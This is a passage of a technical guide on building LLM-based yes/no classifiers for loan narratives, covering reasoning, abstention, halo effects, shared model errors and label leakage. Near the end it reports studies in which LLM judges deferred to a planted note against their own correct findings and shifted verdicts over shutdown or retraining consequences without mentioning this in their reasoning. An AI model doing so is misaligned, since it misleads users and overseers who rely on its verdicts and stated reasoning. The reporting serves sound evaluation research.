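Here t is usually 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others, so lower scores are better. A model that gives YES 0.60 and NO 0.40 scores 0.32 if YES is correct and 0.72 if NO is. A model that is completely certain and wrong scores 2.

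The table shows six of the models. Jev is a decision model, which is built to return probabilities without writing text.

| Model | Reasons first? | Accuracy, all tasks | Accuracy, text classification | Brier score | Median time | Cost per 1,000 requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Yes | 81.1% | 79.7% | 0.232 | 2.3 s | $10.38 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Yes | 80.1% | 79.8% | 0.282 | 2.2 s | $15.05 |
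| GPT-6 Sol | No | 77.4% | 78.0% | 0.340 | 1.4 s | $2.83 |
| Gemma-4-31B | No | 73.9% | 73.7% | 0.474 | 0.06 s | 142 GPU-seconds |
| Jev | No | 72.6% | 73.0% | 0.349 | 0.3 s | $0.05 |
| GPT-6 Luna | No | 71.2% | 72.4% | 0.461 | 1.3 s | $0.14 |

The two reasoning models in the table are the most accurate, but they are different models from the rest, so something other than reasoning may explain the gap. The gap is also much smaller on text classification, the category closest to the loan questions, where Claude Opus 5.5 beat GPT-6 Sol by only 1.7 points, compared with 7.3 on structured data and 7.8 on code.

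Comparing the same model with reasoning on and off is a cleaner test. With up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning, Qwen3.8-27B's accuracy rose from 70.2% to 75.6%. Very short limits lowered accuracy, as when DiffusionGemma fell from 69.7% to 56.3% with only 128 tokens, presumably because it often ran out before finishing. For a designer who wants to save tokens, turning reasoning off is better than cutting it short.

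### Which questions benefit from reasoning?

Guo and colleagues compared direct answers with several kinds of reasoning on three yes/no tasks. This table shows accuracy for direct answers and for long reasoning traces of up to 2,048 tokens:

| Model | Sentiment, direct | Sentiment, long | Irony, direct | Irony, long | Sarcasm, direct | Sarcasm, long |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.5% | 95.6% | 85.4% | 86.9% | 82.8% | 86.5% |
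| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 94.0% | 94.9% | 71.6% | 78.2% | 58.8% | 70.9% |
| Kimi K2 | 94.7% | 93.9% | 71.7% | 80.1% | 61.4% | 77.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.4% | 94.6% | 79.3% | 77.7% | 74.9% | 73.9% |
| Qwen3-Max | 94.8% | 95.4% | 79.0% | 75.5% | 68.3% | 67.3% |

Reasoning hardly changed the results for sentiment, which is usually plain from the words. For irony and sarcasm, where the intended meaning differs from the literal one, three models did better with reasoning and two did worse.

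Huang and Wang found a similar pattern when they switched reasoning on and off in seven open models. Without examples in the prompt, reasoning changed F1 by between −0.9 and +2.1 points when the models classified film reviews as positive or negative. When they chose among 27 emotions, it helped six of the seven by up to 16 points. The study's headline result, a 19.9-point loss from reasoning on film reviews, comes from comparing two different models, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, and the loss disappears when the prompt includes examples.

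The losses on easy reviews may come from too much deliberation. Huang and Wang describe traces in which a model read a clearly positive review, gave weight to a minor complaint such as a weak subplot, and occasionally changed its verdict. The same could happen with a loan narrative that names a freezer, if the model wonders whether the borrower has committed to buying it. Tsymbalov's checks also scored lower when the model could reason than when it answered with a single token.

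Other results favour reasoning. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) found that reasoning models consistently did better than non-reasoning ones when the prompt included annotation guidelines, and that the advantage was weaker without them. This is relevant to a classifier with scope rationales, because a long note has conditions to check in turn. In *AstroAlertBench* (2026), reasoning added 7 to 12 points for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and a large Qwen model, but the task was to sort astronomical observations into five classes, partly from images. But in the codebook study by Nakamura and colleagues, an instruction to reason step by step hardly helped.

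The results suggest having the model answer directly when the evidence is a phrase that a reader could point to, as with "Does the narrative say what the money will buy?" They suggest trying reasoning when the model has to infer something, as with "Is the borrower's plan realistic?", or apply a complicated note. Running the labelled sample with and without reasoning will show whether reasoning corrects more answers than it changes from right to wrong.

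### Stability and cost

Guo and colleagues ran every test five times with random sampling. On the irony task, asking for step-by-step reasoning slightly increased the standard deviation of accuracy across runs for four of the five large models, for example from 0.28 to 0.87 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. But two runs can both score 80% and still disagree about many texts, so a designer who needs stable answers should count how many answers change between runs.

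The requested format can affect this count. Parikh (2026), in *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, asked for one-word answers to 31 open-ended prompts and found that requesting JSON made the answers less varied, though the most common answer usually stayed the same. If yes/no answers behave similarly, repeated runs in JSON will make unclear narratives look clearer than they are.

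Reasoning can also make the model's probabilities less useful. When Qwen3.8-27B reasoned, its average confidence in its chosen answer rose from 81.4% to 97.4%, far more than its accuracy did, and its Brier score worsened from 0.391 to 0.430. This is probably because a trace that ends in "so the answer is YES" makes YES almost certain as the next token, whether or not the trace is right. A confidence threshold for sending doubtful narratives to a person then catches fewer of them.

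Asking 30 questions about each of 5,000 narratives takes 150,000 requests. At the prices in the System1-Arena table, these would cost about $21 with GPT-6 Luna, $425 with GPT-6 Sol and $1,557 with Claude Opus 5.5. Actual costs depend on the length of the narratives and notes.

Within a single model, the number of extra tokens depends on the kind of reasoning. Guo and colleagues' efficiency figures imply that, compared with answering directly, GPT-5.2 used about twice as many tokens on the irony task when it reasoned step by step, four times as many with long traces and 15 times as many when it took a vote over several traces. The vote was 1.1 points more accurate than the direct answer.

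### Reasoning freely, then restricting the answer

A designer can combine reasoning with a strict answer format. Ray advises designers to "reason free, constrain late", so that masking applies only to the final answer. Lee and colleagues had the model answer freely in one call and put its answer into the required format in a second. This significantly improved open-weight models' accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and reduced it in two. Nguyen and colleagues tested a single-call version, in which masking starts only when the reasoning ends. It added fewer than 15 tokens.

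If the reasoning has to go in JSON, the field for it should come before the answer. In their prompt, Huang and Wang asked for the sentiment first and an explanation second. A model writes from left to right, so an explanation written after the answer can't influence it.

### What does NO mean when the text is silent?

Sometimes the text doesn't address the question, and neither reasoning nor masking solves this problem. Suppose the question is "Has the borrower repaid an earlier loan?" and the narrative never mentions earlier loans. If the model can answer only YES or NO, it will probably answer NO, unless it relies on memory or guesswork. This borrower then gets the same zero in the table as one who wrote "I still owe money on my last loan".

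In *When Absence Is Evidence*, Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026) explain when failing to find something justifies a "no". In their example, someone checks whether any paper at a conference has a certain phrase in its title and doesn't find the phrase in a list of titles. If the list is the full index for the conference, the answer is "no". The answer is "unknown" if the list contains only the top 20 search results, or if it is a complete index of the main track alone, because the paper could be in another track.

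The rule has two conditions. The evidence must be complete for the scope that it covers, and that scope must include everything the question asks about:

`silence means "no" only if E is complete and scope(question) ⊆ scope(E)`

If the model has the whole narrative and the narrative doesn't mention what the money will buy, the answer to "Does the narrative say what the money will buy?" is NO, because the question is only about the narrative. "Has the borrower repaid an earlier loan?" is about the borrower's life, which a short narrative doesn't cover, so if the narrative doesn't mention repayment, the answer is "unknown". Even for the first question, a missing mention doesn't justify a NO if software has cut the narrative to its first 300 characters, because the purchase could be in the missing part.

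Models often confuse "no" with "unknown". Min and colleagues wrote 2,500 pairs of examples. Both examples in a pair had the same question and the same listed facts, but the evidence was complete enough to justify "no" in only one of them. In the table, a "false no" is a "no" where the answer should have been "unknown", and a "false unknown" is the reverse.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B, false no | Qwen3.5-9B, false unknown | Claude Haiku 4.5, false no | Claude Haiku 4.5, false unknown | Gemma-4-12B, false no | Gemma-4-12B, false unknown |
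| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No rule | 37.2% | 21.6% | 40.8% | 11.8% | 76.0% | 0.9% |
| Rule stated | 26.9% | 13.2% | 13.3% | 19.6% | 44.6% | 5.4% |
| Rule and step-by-step reasoning | 27.9% | 4.4% | 12.4% | 7.8% | 24.8% | 4.9% |
| Rule and "unknown" as the default | 13.0% | 30.6% | 12.1% | 21.7% | 31.0% | 6.8% |

All three models tended to answer "no" incorrectly when the prompt didn't state the rule, even though "unknown" was a permitted answer. Making "unknown" the default reduced that error but produced more false unknowns, which rose from 13.2% to 30.6% for Qwen.

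The models did worst on cases where only the type of source implied that the evidence was incomplete. Even with the rule and step-by-step reasoning, they correctly answered "unknown" in 7% to 22% of these cases. When the same kind of hint implied that the evidence was complete, they answered 92% to 99% of cases correctly. A loan narrative resembles the difficult cases, since nothing in it indicates that the borrower has left things out.

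Models made the same kind of error in a test with real documents. When the evidence was an incomplete list of conference papers, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly answered "unknown" 27.8% of the time with the rule and reasoning, and Gemma-4-12B did so 3.4% of the time. These are small or inexpensive models, and frontier models may do better.

### Adding an abstention option

The simplest remedy is again to ask about the narrative instead of the borrower. The question "Does the narrative mention an earlier loan repaid?" has a correct YES or NO answer for every complete narrative. A NO still doesn't mean that the borrower failed to repay a loan, which matters when interpreting the combiner's weights.

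If the designer needs to distinguish silence from a real negative, the question needs a third answer. The prompt should define all three:

> **Question:** Has the borrower repaid an earlier loan?
>
> **YES:** The narrative states that the borrower repaid one.
>
> **NO:** The narrative states that the borrower has never had a loan or has not repaid one.
>
> **UNSTATED:** The narrative gives no information either way.

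Under these definitions, NO now requires a statement in the text, just as YES does, so the model doesn't have to judge how complete a narrative is. Min and colleagues found most errors in that judgment.

The list of permitted outputs also has to include the third answer. Otherwise, masking forbids the correct answer when the third answer is correct, and the proof that masking does no harm no longer applies. In the earlier example, suppose the 0.50 outside YES and NO belonged to UNSTATED. If UNSTATED is permitted, Z equals 1 and the probabilities stay at 0.30 for YES, 0.20 for NO and 0.50 for UNSTATED, which makes UNSTATED the most likely answer. The two-answer format would have turned the same probabilities into a 60% YES.

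"NOT STATED" would be a riskier label because some models may split it so that the first token is "NO". Software that reads only the first token could then confuse "NOT STATED" with "NO".

The combiner needs a way to represent the third answer, UNSTATED. Muric and colleagues use 0.5, which assumes that silence falls halfway between YES and NO. With enough labelled loans, a regression can instead use separate columns for YES and UNSTATED, and estimate whether borrowers who say nothing about earlier loans do better or worse than those who report a problem.

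UNSTATED should not also cover answers the model is unsure about. "To buy stock for her shop" does state something about the purchase, but the model may be unsure whether it is specific enough. That case needs a clearer scope rationale or a person's decision, while a narrative that never mentions earlier loans needs neither. If both are coded UNSTATED, the designer can't tell from the table whether to revise the question or accept that the information is missing.

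## Should the questions be asked one at a time or together?

The loan prompt contains one question, so a classifier with 30 questions needs 30 prompts for each narrative. A designer can instead put all 30 questions into one prompt, as Butler and colleagues did with their ten. This costs less because the prompt includes the narrative only once.

With a joint prompt, the model's answers can also depend on more than the narrative. The model generates its answers in order, so earlier ones can influence later ones. After three YES answers in a row, a fourth may become more likely regardless of the narrative. The model can also use all the questions before it answers any of them, and together they may reveal the target even if no single question does.

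### The halo effect

A reader who likes a narrative may judge everything about it too generously. Psychologists call this the *halo effect*, in which one overall impression influences the answers to separate questions. Edward Thorndike described it in human ratings in 1920. In the loan task, a good impression of a warm and fluent narrative might be counted twice, as a YES for naming a purchase and a YES for describing the borrower's work, although the narrative does neither.

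Correlated answers alone don't prove a halo. Borrowers who write long narratives probably tend to both name a purchase and describe their work, so even correct answers to the two questions would be correlated. A measure of halo has to remove the part of the correlation that comes from the texts.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, did this for essay grading. A statistical model predicts each score from the essay's overall quality, the grader's severity and the difficulty of the criterion. The residual is what the prediction leaves over:

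`residual = actual score − predicted score`

Suppose the prediction is 120 points for both grammar and argument, and a grader gives 160 for both, so both residuals are +40. Sunkavalli's measure of halo is the correlation between a grader's residuals on two criteria, averaged over all pairs of criteria. It is positive when the grader tends to be too generous, or too harsh, on several criteria at once.

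A designer with hand-answered narratives can use a simpler version, in which the residual is the model's answer minus the person's. A wrong YES is +1, a wrong NO is −1 and a correct answer is 0. If wrong YES answers to different questions tend to fall on the same narratives, the model's overall impression of the narrative is a likely cause. This check needs a large sample, since 200 narratives with a 10% error rate contain only 20 errors per question.

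### Do models have a stronger halo than people?

Sunkavalli pre-registered the audit's hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data. Twelve models graded 977 Brazilian practice-exam essays on five criteria, giving all five scores in one reply. Their halo averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49 across models. For comparison, trained human graders averaged 0.15 on two sets of English essays. The difference was just above the 0.10 margin Sunkavalli had set in advance.

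This compared different essays, criteria and languages. Sunkavalli therefore had 11 of the models grade the English essays on the criteria that the humans had used, and fitted one statistical model to everyone's scores on each set. Fitting them together in a single calibration reversed the result:

| Graders | Halo, first English set | Halo, second English set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two humans, calibrated without the models | 0.00 to 0.07 | 0.26 |
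| Two humans, calibrated with the models | 0.36 and 0.47 | 0.53 and 0.59 |
| Models, calibrated with the humans | 0.07 to 0.36 (median 0.19) | 0.27 to 0.58 (median 0.37) |

The humans' halo rose sharply although their scores had not changed, probably because the estimate of each essay's quality had changed. When only the two humans' scores are used for that estimate, any impression they share counts as quality. When 11 models are added, they probably dominate the estimate, so an impression the models share counts as quality and a human's different view looks like halo. If so, the second comparison favours the models. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved and acknowledges running the check only after seeing the first result.

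In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested more directly whether models can keep criteria apart. They wrote clear definitions for 11 aspects of text quality, so that vague wording could not explain the results, and then altered texts in 18 ways, each aimed at particular aspects. They concluded that models confused the criteria.

Two newer models did better in November 2026. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026) had Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, each with about 27 billion parameters, rate 1,600 news summaries on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, using a separate prompt for each criterion. The researchers calculated Krippendorff's alpha between the same rater's scores on different criteria, so a high value means the rater treats the criteria as interchangeable.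 The average was 0.45 for crowd workers, 0.05 for experts, 0.10 for Gemma and 0.06 for Qwen.

By this measure, the models separated the criteria about as sharply as the experts did, but they grouped them differently. The experts' consistency and fluency scores tended to agree (0.43), while Gemma's tended to disagree (−0.42). Harsh fluency scores may also explain part of the separation, because alpha falls when a rater scores one criterion consistently lower. Both models agreed with the experts on fluency less than chance would predict, so distinct answers are not necessarily accurate. The study had no joint prompt, so it doesn't show that separate prompts caused the separation.

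### Does asking separately help?

The most direct evidence on halo comes from a follow-up by Sunkavalli, which was not pre-registered. Six inexpensive models regraded 125 of the Brazilian essays, with a separate call for each criterion. The median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six models improved.

Telling the model to keep its answers independent is a weaker remedy. In *Multi-Crit* (2025), GPT-4o compared pairs of AI responses on several criteria. It did clearly worse on every measure when one prompt covered all the criteria, even though that prompt included an instruction not to let the judgement on one criterion influence another. The effect varied between models.

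The order of the questions also matters in a joint prompt. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) had six open models score stories on six criteria and summaries on four, rotating the criteria so that each appeared equally often in every position. The order significantly shifted the scores. Shuffling the questions for each narrative would prevent any one question from always benefiting or suffering from its position, but would add some random noise.

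Reducing halo does not necessarily make answers more accurate. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) had 12 models compare 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages on five criteria. Using a separate call for each criterion lowered F1, averaged over the possible verdicts, by 0.2 points when the models answered directly and by 3.0 points when they wrote a reasoning trace before each verdict. The traces in separate calls were twice as long, which may have created more chances for errors in reasoning that led to a wrong verdict. The drop may also reflect a halo in the human labels, since one person judged all five criteria for each pair. A model with a similar halo would match those labels better.

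### One criterion or the whole rubric

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports the largest recent comparison. It uses 5,003 judgements, each pairing one text with one criterion. The 1,021 texts come from seven public benchmarks with human labels, which the researchers divided into nine panels. Two panels have yes/no criteria, one for students' chemistry answers and the other for chatbots' replies to health questions. The other seven mostly use graded scales, for learner essays, dialogues and long answers.

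Three fast, inexpensive LLMs judged every text twice, once with a separate request for each criterion (5,003 requests) and once with the whole rubric in a single request (1,021 requests). In both cases, the models reasoned and wrote an explanation.

| | GPT-5.6 Luna | Gemini 3.8 Flash | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost, one criterion at a time | $1.84 | $20.59 | $4.18 |
| Cost, whole rubric | $1.01 | $11.52 | $3.40 |
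| Accuracy change with the whole rubric | +1.5 points | +1.4 points | +0.3 points |
| The same, without the learner essays | −0.5 points | −0.7 points | +1.2 points |
| Verdicts that differed between the two methods | 24.3% | 11.6% | 22.6% |
| Verdicts that differed when a whole-rubric request was repeated | 13.8% | 7.4% | 12.1% |

Asking the questions one at a time did not make the models more accurate overall. On the yes/no panels, accuracy with the whole rubric was between 0.9 points lower and 2.2 points higher than with one criterion at a time. The largest changes were on the learner essays, where Luna and Gemini gained about six points with the whole rubric. Both had graded those essays far too harshly one criterion at a time, with accuracies of only 14% and 30%, and the whole rubric made them somewhat more lenient. But it lowered Luna's accuracy by 5.3 points on long answers to everyday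 questions and Gemini's by 4.5 points on assistants' replies.

Changing the method changed more verdicts than repeating a request did, so it affected which answers were wrong even where it barely affected how many. This can matter for a question-based classifier because a combiner can often tolerate one wrong answer in each of five rows, but five wrong answers in the same row will probably produce a wrong prediction. Rao and Callison-Burch did not measure halo, and their accuracy figures can't show whether the whole-rubric errors were more clustered within rows.

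More reasoning made little difference to accuracy either. Going from medium to high effort raised the cost by 25% for Luna, 33% for DeepSeek and 108% for Gemini, but accuracy over all the panels stayed within half a point of the original runs.

The study mainly tested whether a decision model, which returns only probabilities, could replace these judges. The researchers tested Jev (one of the models in System1-Arena) and Perplexity's Decider, giving each model all the criteria for a text in one request. Jev judged everything in 29 seconds for $0.063. Across both ways of asking, the LLMs cost 16 to 357 times as much as a decision model and took 5 to 350 times as long.

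The decision models were often as accurate as the LLMs working one criterion at a time. Jev was significantly better in four of 27 comparisons and worse in four, and three of its four wins were on the yes/no panels. The Decider was better in eight and worse in five. A decision model is therefore a serious option for a classifier with many plain yes/no questions. However, the researchers did not test whether the questions in one request influence each other's answers, so a designer would have to check for this halo effect.

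### When is isolation worth its price?

Sending 4.9 times as many requests raised the LLMs' costs by a factor of only 1.2 to 1.8. Most of the spending was on reasoning and explanations, which the models produced for every criterion either way. A classifier that asks for one word has almost no output to pay for, so its cost depends mainly on the length of the prompts. If the narrative and fixed instructions take T tokens, and each question with its scope note and examples takes Q, then k questions need:

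`separately: k × (T + Q)`

`together: T + k × Q`

With T = 250, Q = 150 and 30 questions, separate prompts use 12,000 tokens per narrative and a joint prompt uses 4,750, a ratio of 2.5. With 240 questions, as in *Rule Forest*, the ratio would rise only to 2.6, because the notes and examples make up most of the joint prompt. The length of the text matters much more than the number of questions. For a document of 2,000 tokens with 50 tokens of instructions, 30 separate prompts use ten times as many tokens as a joint one.

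Prompt caching can reduce the difference in cost. Some providers charge less for the opening of a prompt if a recent request began the same way. Rao and Callison-Burch put the criterion before the text, so Luna's cache covered little beyond the general instructions and they paid for the text in full each time. The loan prompt has the same order, but moving the narrative to the top and the question to the end would let the narrative be cached across questions, if the shared opening is long enough to qualify.

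For short texts such as loan narratives, asking one question per prompt is a sensible default. It matters most when people will read the answers as an explanation of the prediction or interpret the combiner's weights, because a halo effect makes both misleading. It probably also matters more for questions of degree, such as "Is the borrower's plan realistic?", because an overall impression can more easily influence the answers. A joint prompt is easier to justify for long documents and for questions whose evidence a reader could point to, as long as the list of questions doesn't reveal the target.

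A designer can test both methods on a few hundred narratives with hand-answered questions, running the joint prompt twice and the separate prompts once. If the two methods disagree no more often than the two joint runs disagree with each other, and errors are no more clustered in the joint answers than in the separate ones, the cheaper method is good enough.

### Can a second model catch the errors?

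The money saved by using a joint prompt could pay for a second model that checks the first. The check works only if the two models make different mistakes. Decision models seemed promising because, unlike the LLMs, they don't reason in text before answering.

Rao and Callison-Burch compared Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of the seven graded panels, 84 in total, with the three LLMs' answers. Of the 252 LLM verdicts, 242 (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. If the errors were independent, the expected share would be 50.3%. That baseline is how often each LLM gave the same wrong answer to other texts with the same criterion and correct label, so it already accounts for a model that is harsh in general. The LLMs repeated the Decider's most confident errors 86.5% of the time, against an expected 47.9%. More expensive models from the same three companies still repeated Jev's errors 94.8%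 of the time.

Some of these errors may reflect disputable labels. On the panels with several human raters, 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors were on judgements that had divided the raters. But disputable labels can't explain the repeats on texts where the raters were unanimous. The pattern also appeared on the health panel's yes/no questions, where the LLMs repeated 32 of 36 verdicts for Jev, and 44.4% for the Decider against an expected 24.8%.

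Mikhailov and colleagues found that LLMs share errors too. When one of their five best models was wrong, another was wrong 69% of the time, compared with 38% overall.

Suppose two models each answer the purchase question wrongly for 200 of 1,000 narratives. If their errors are independent, the second model repeats 40 of the first one's errors and disagrees with the other 160. The models then agree on 680 narratives, and about 6% of those answers are wrong. If the second model instead repeats 70% of the first one's errors, it disagrees with only 60 of them. The models then agree on 880 narratives, and about 16% of those answers are wrong, only slightly below the 20% error rate of one model alone.

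Shared errors also limit cascades, in which a cheap model answers every question and passes those it is least confident about to a stronger model. A cascade can beat the stronger model only by keeping the cheap model's correct answers to questions the stronger one would have got wrong. With Jev first and the three inexpensive LLMs as fallbacks, no cascade beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points, even when the researchers used the correct answers to choose the confidence threshold. Cascades did save money. When the LLMs judged one criterion at a time, a Jev-first cascade matched the best LLM on seven of the nine panels for less than half its cost.

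In Rao and Callison-Burch's tests, the median verdict of several judges never significantly beat the best single judge. A majority vote of Mikhailov and colleagues' five best models scored 48.9, slightly below the best model's 49.4. A second model is therefore more useful for finding some doubtful answers than for confirming the rest.

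## How can the final label reach a model that was never told it?

Errors do more harm to a question-based classifier when they correlate with the final label. If a model wrongly answers YES to a question about purchases mostly for loans that lenders went on to fund, the column of answers contains information about funding that has nothing to do with purchases. This is label leakage, and it can happen even when the prompt never states a loan's outcome.

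### What counts as leakage?

Let C be the correct answer to a question, A the model's answer and Y the target. An answer leaks if A helps to predict Y even for someone who already knows C. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, express this as conditional mutual information:

`I(A; Y | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | A, C)`

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, and a fair coin toss has one bit of it. H(Y | C) is the uncertainty about the target that remains for someone who knows the correct answer, and H(Y | A, C) is what remains for someone who also knows the model's answer. If the model's answer adds no further information about the target, the two are equal and the leakage is zero.

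Here is an invented sample of 1,000 narratives, half from funded loans and half from expired ones:

| Correct answer | Model's answer | Funded | Expired |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YES | YES | 300 | 150 |
| YES | NO | 100 | 50 |
| NO | YES | 30 | 30 |
| NO | NO | 70 | 270 |

The correct answer is YES for 400 of the funded loans and only 200 of the expired ones. This correlation is the reason for asking the question, and it isn't leakage, since a model that made no mistakes would reproduce it with a leakage of zero. The model's missed purchases aren't leakage either. It misses a quarter of them in each class, so these mistakes carry no information about funding.

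The leak is in the narratives that name no purchase, where the model wrongly answers YES for 30% of the funded ones (30 of 100) and 10% of the expired ones (30 of 300). Knowing the correct answers leaves 0.875 bits of uncertainty about funding, and also knowing the model's answers leaves 0.860. The leakage is the difference, 0.015 bits, which is about an eighth of the 0.125 bits that the correct answers provide.

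Some researchers compare I(A; Y) with I(C; Y) instead. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines leakage about the target as I(A; Y) being greater than I(C; Y). *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) divides the difference by H(Y) and counts negative values as zero. In the example, this measure would show no leakage. The model's answers provide only 0.066 bits about funding because its ordinary mistakes removed more information than the leak added. The conditional version avoids this problem, so it is the better definition for a classifier whose answers contain both kinds of error.

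*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) notes that even accurate concepts can leak, meaning they carry information about the label that isn't part of the concept. For example, a model that makes only 20 errors in 1,000 answers still leaks if all 20 are wrong YES answers for funded loans.

A positive value doesn't prove that the model inferred the target. Suppose funded borrowers write longer narratives that mention more goods they already own, which are easy to mistake for purchases. Even a model that hadn't inferred the target would then give more wrong YES answers for funded loans. Both problems distort the combiner's weights, but a clearer scope note can fix errors caused by confusing texts, while any hint in the prompt has to be removed.

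There are two other innocent explanations. The person who supplied the "correct" answers may have made mistakes that the model avoided, in which case the model's answers do contain more information. Or the purchase answer may reflect evidence that belongs to another question, such as how the borrower earns a living. Espinosa Zarlenga calls this inter-concept leakage, and the halo effect is one way it can arise. Makonnen and colleagues define C as the correct answers to all the questions, so evidence that another question covers no longer counts as leakage about the target.

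### Hints in the instructions

The most obvious route is a purpose statement, but a prompt can reveal its purpose in several places. This version of the loan prompt does so three times:

> You screen loan requests for the risk that they will expire unfunded. Does the narrative say what the money will buy? A named good or service counts as YES. A general aim counts as NO because lenders distrust it. Answer with {"funding_signal": "YES"} or {"funding_signal": "NO"}.

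The question itself is fine. The repaired version changes the role, the reason in the scope note and the name of the output field:

> **Role:** You answer questions about short texts.
>
> **Question:** Does the narrative say what the money will buy?
>
> **Scope:** A named good or service counts as YES. A general aim counts as NO because it doesn't say what the borrower will buy.
>
> Answer with {"answer": "YES"} or {"answer": "NO"}.

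Field names are easy to overlook because programmers choose them for the software that reads the output, which usually contains the final label. That software can rename the field after the model has answered.

Telling the model not to guess the final label can also reveal what that label is. A prompt in *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) tells a model that it is a "blinded response adjudicator" and should not infer which experimental condition produced the response. The loan equivalent, "Do not guess whether this loan was funded", would name the target it is meant to hide, so "Use only what the narrative states" is safer.

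### How much does a purpose statement matter?

A direct test would compare a model's errors in each class when it answers the same narrow questions with and without being told the target. Published tests of this kind are hard to find, so the harm from stating the purpose is inferred from experiments on related hints.

The closest study, *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026), tested how models' verdicts change when they are told which verdict to expect. Four models judged whether AI agents had completed tasks such as migrating a database. The models could run code and inspect the results. The researchers first took the majority of three verdicts given without a hint. They then collected three more after adding a note that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and confidently reached the opposite conclusion. The note overturned up to 40% of a model's correct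 verdicts, depending on the model and dataset.

The strongest judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, had their verdicts overturned more often when they took more steps to investigate. In 67% to 75% of their harmful reversals, they checked the work, stated the right conclusion and then deferred to the note. The two open-weight judges were overturned less often when they investigated more.

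The hint's wording made a large difference. When Sonnet had to mark which kinds of error a failed attempt contained, a note asserting that an error was present changed its answers far more than a note asking it to check for that error. Notes with "definitely" changed its answers more than notes with "might". A note that named a source but asserted nothing had about the same effect as filler text of the same length.

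These results suggest that the loan's own outcome would be the most damaging thing to put in the prompt, followed closely by a judgment of the particular narrative, such as "An analyst has already rated this request as weak." "Lenders distrust general aims" probably has a smaller effect because it isn't about this borrower.

Telling a model what will follow from its answers may change those answers, even if the prompt never mentions the final label. In the study by Gupta and colleagues, the added sentence described only the consequences of the judge's scores, such as retraining or shutting down the model under evaluation. The judge's verdicts shifted most on subtly harmful answers and hardly changed on formulaic refusals, which are clearly safe. In the loan task too, answers would presumably shift most on borderline narratives such as "to buy stock for her shop".

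A shift of this kind leaks the label when the model becomes lenient towards borrowers who seem likely to get funded and strict towards the rest. If a purpose statement made the model equally lenient towards every borrower, the column would become less accurate but no more informative about funding. Gupta and colleagues did not test for this leakage because their sentence gave the judge no reason to treat one text differently from another.

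Reading the model's reasoning is unlikely to reveal the problem. Gupta and colleagues searched 4,560 of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces for words about retraining, deployment or other consequences, and found none. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) also found that LLM judges often changed their verdicts in response to irrelevant cues, such as a text's supposed source or date, without mentioning them. Since a purpose statement adds nothing the model needs, removing it is a sensible precaution even though the size of the risk is unknown.

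### Questions that give the target away

A prompt can be free of purpose statements and still ask for the target in other words:

> **Leaking:** Is this a request that people would want to support?
>
> **Repaired:** Does the narrative say what the money will buy?

The leaking question calls for a forecast of funding. The leakage formula can't detect this fault. If a question restates the target, the correct answer C is nearly the same as Y, so the model's answer can add almost no further information about Y, and the measured leakage is close to zero. Someone has to find such questions by reading them. A useful check is whether a person could answer the question from the narrative alone, without knowing what lenders like.

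The question "Is the borrower's plan realistic?" is an intermediate case. It isn't about lenders, but answering it takes an overall judgement of the request, which could also be used to predict funding. Such a judgement is less likely to affect the answers to narrower questions about prices, customers or earlier experience.

A set of questions can also reveal what no single question does. Consider this list in one prompt:

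> 1. Does the narrative say what the money will buy?
> 2. Does it mention an earlier loan repaid?
> 3. Does it say how the borrower will earn enough to repay?
> 4. Does it ask lenders for their support?

The list makes it fairly clear that someone is assessing a loan request. Asking one question per prompt removes this clue. If that costs too much, a designer can put related questions in different batches or mix in unrelated ones, such as whether the narrative mentions the weather. Whether the unrelated questions help is untested, and they produce answers that nobody needs.

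Even if the prompt asks only a single neutral question, the narrative is still recognisably a request for a loan. A model may infer that its answers will be used to predict something about the loan, although it could just as easily infer repayment as funding. The designer controls only the hints that the prompt adds.

### Examples chosen by outcome

Examples in the prompt can reveal the final label even when every answer in them is correct. Suppose the question is whether a loan narrative names a purchase, and the designer takes two "yes" examples from funded loans and two "no" examples from expired ones. The two groups will also differ in whatever else separates funded loans from expired ones, perhaps length or a cheerful tone, and the model could base its answers on that difference.

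The repair is to make the answers and the outcomes vary independently:

| Example | Answer in the prompt | Outcome, kept out of the prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "to buy two sewing machines" | YES | funded |
| "to pay her son's school fees" | YES | expired |
| "to expand her tailoring shop" | NO | funded |
| "to buy stock for her shop" | NO | expired |

This matters more for whole narratives than for short phrases, which have little tone to imitate. It also applies to examples that software retrieves automatically. If the bank of answered cases stores outcomes too, the retrieval code should copy the answers into the prompt but not the outcomes.

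### Explanations written with the label in view

Some designers attach to each example an explanation written by a language model. They usually show that model the text and its label and ask for the reasoning that leads from the text to the label.

Shi, Bian and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*, used this method to build a collection of about 250,000 explanations for Chinese classification tasks. Two human raters judged the explanations to be better when the model writing them saw the correct label. Explanations written without the label were short and sometimes reached the wrong answer.

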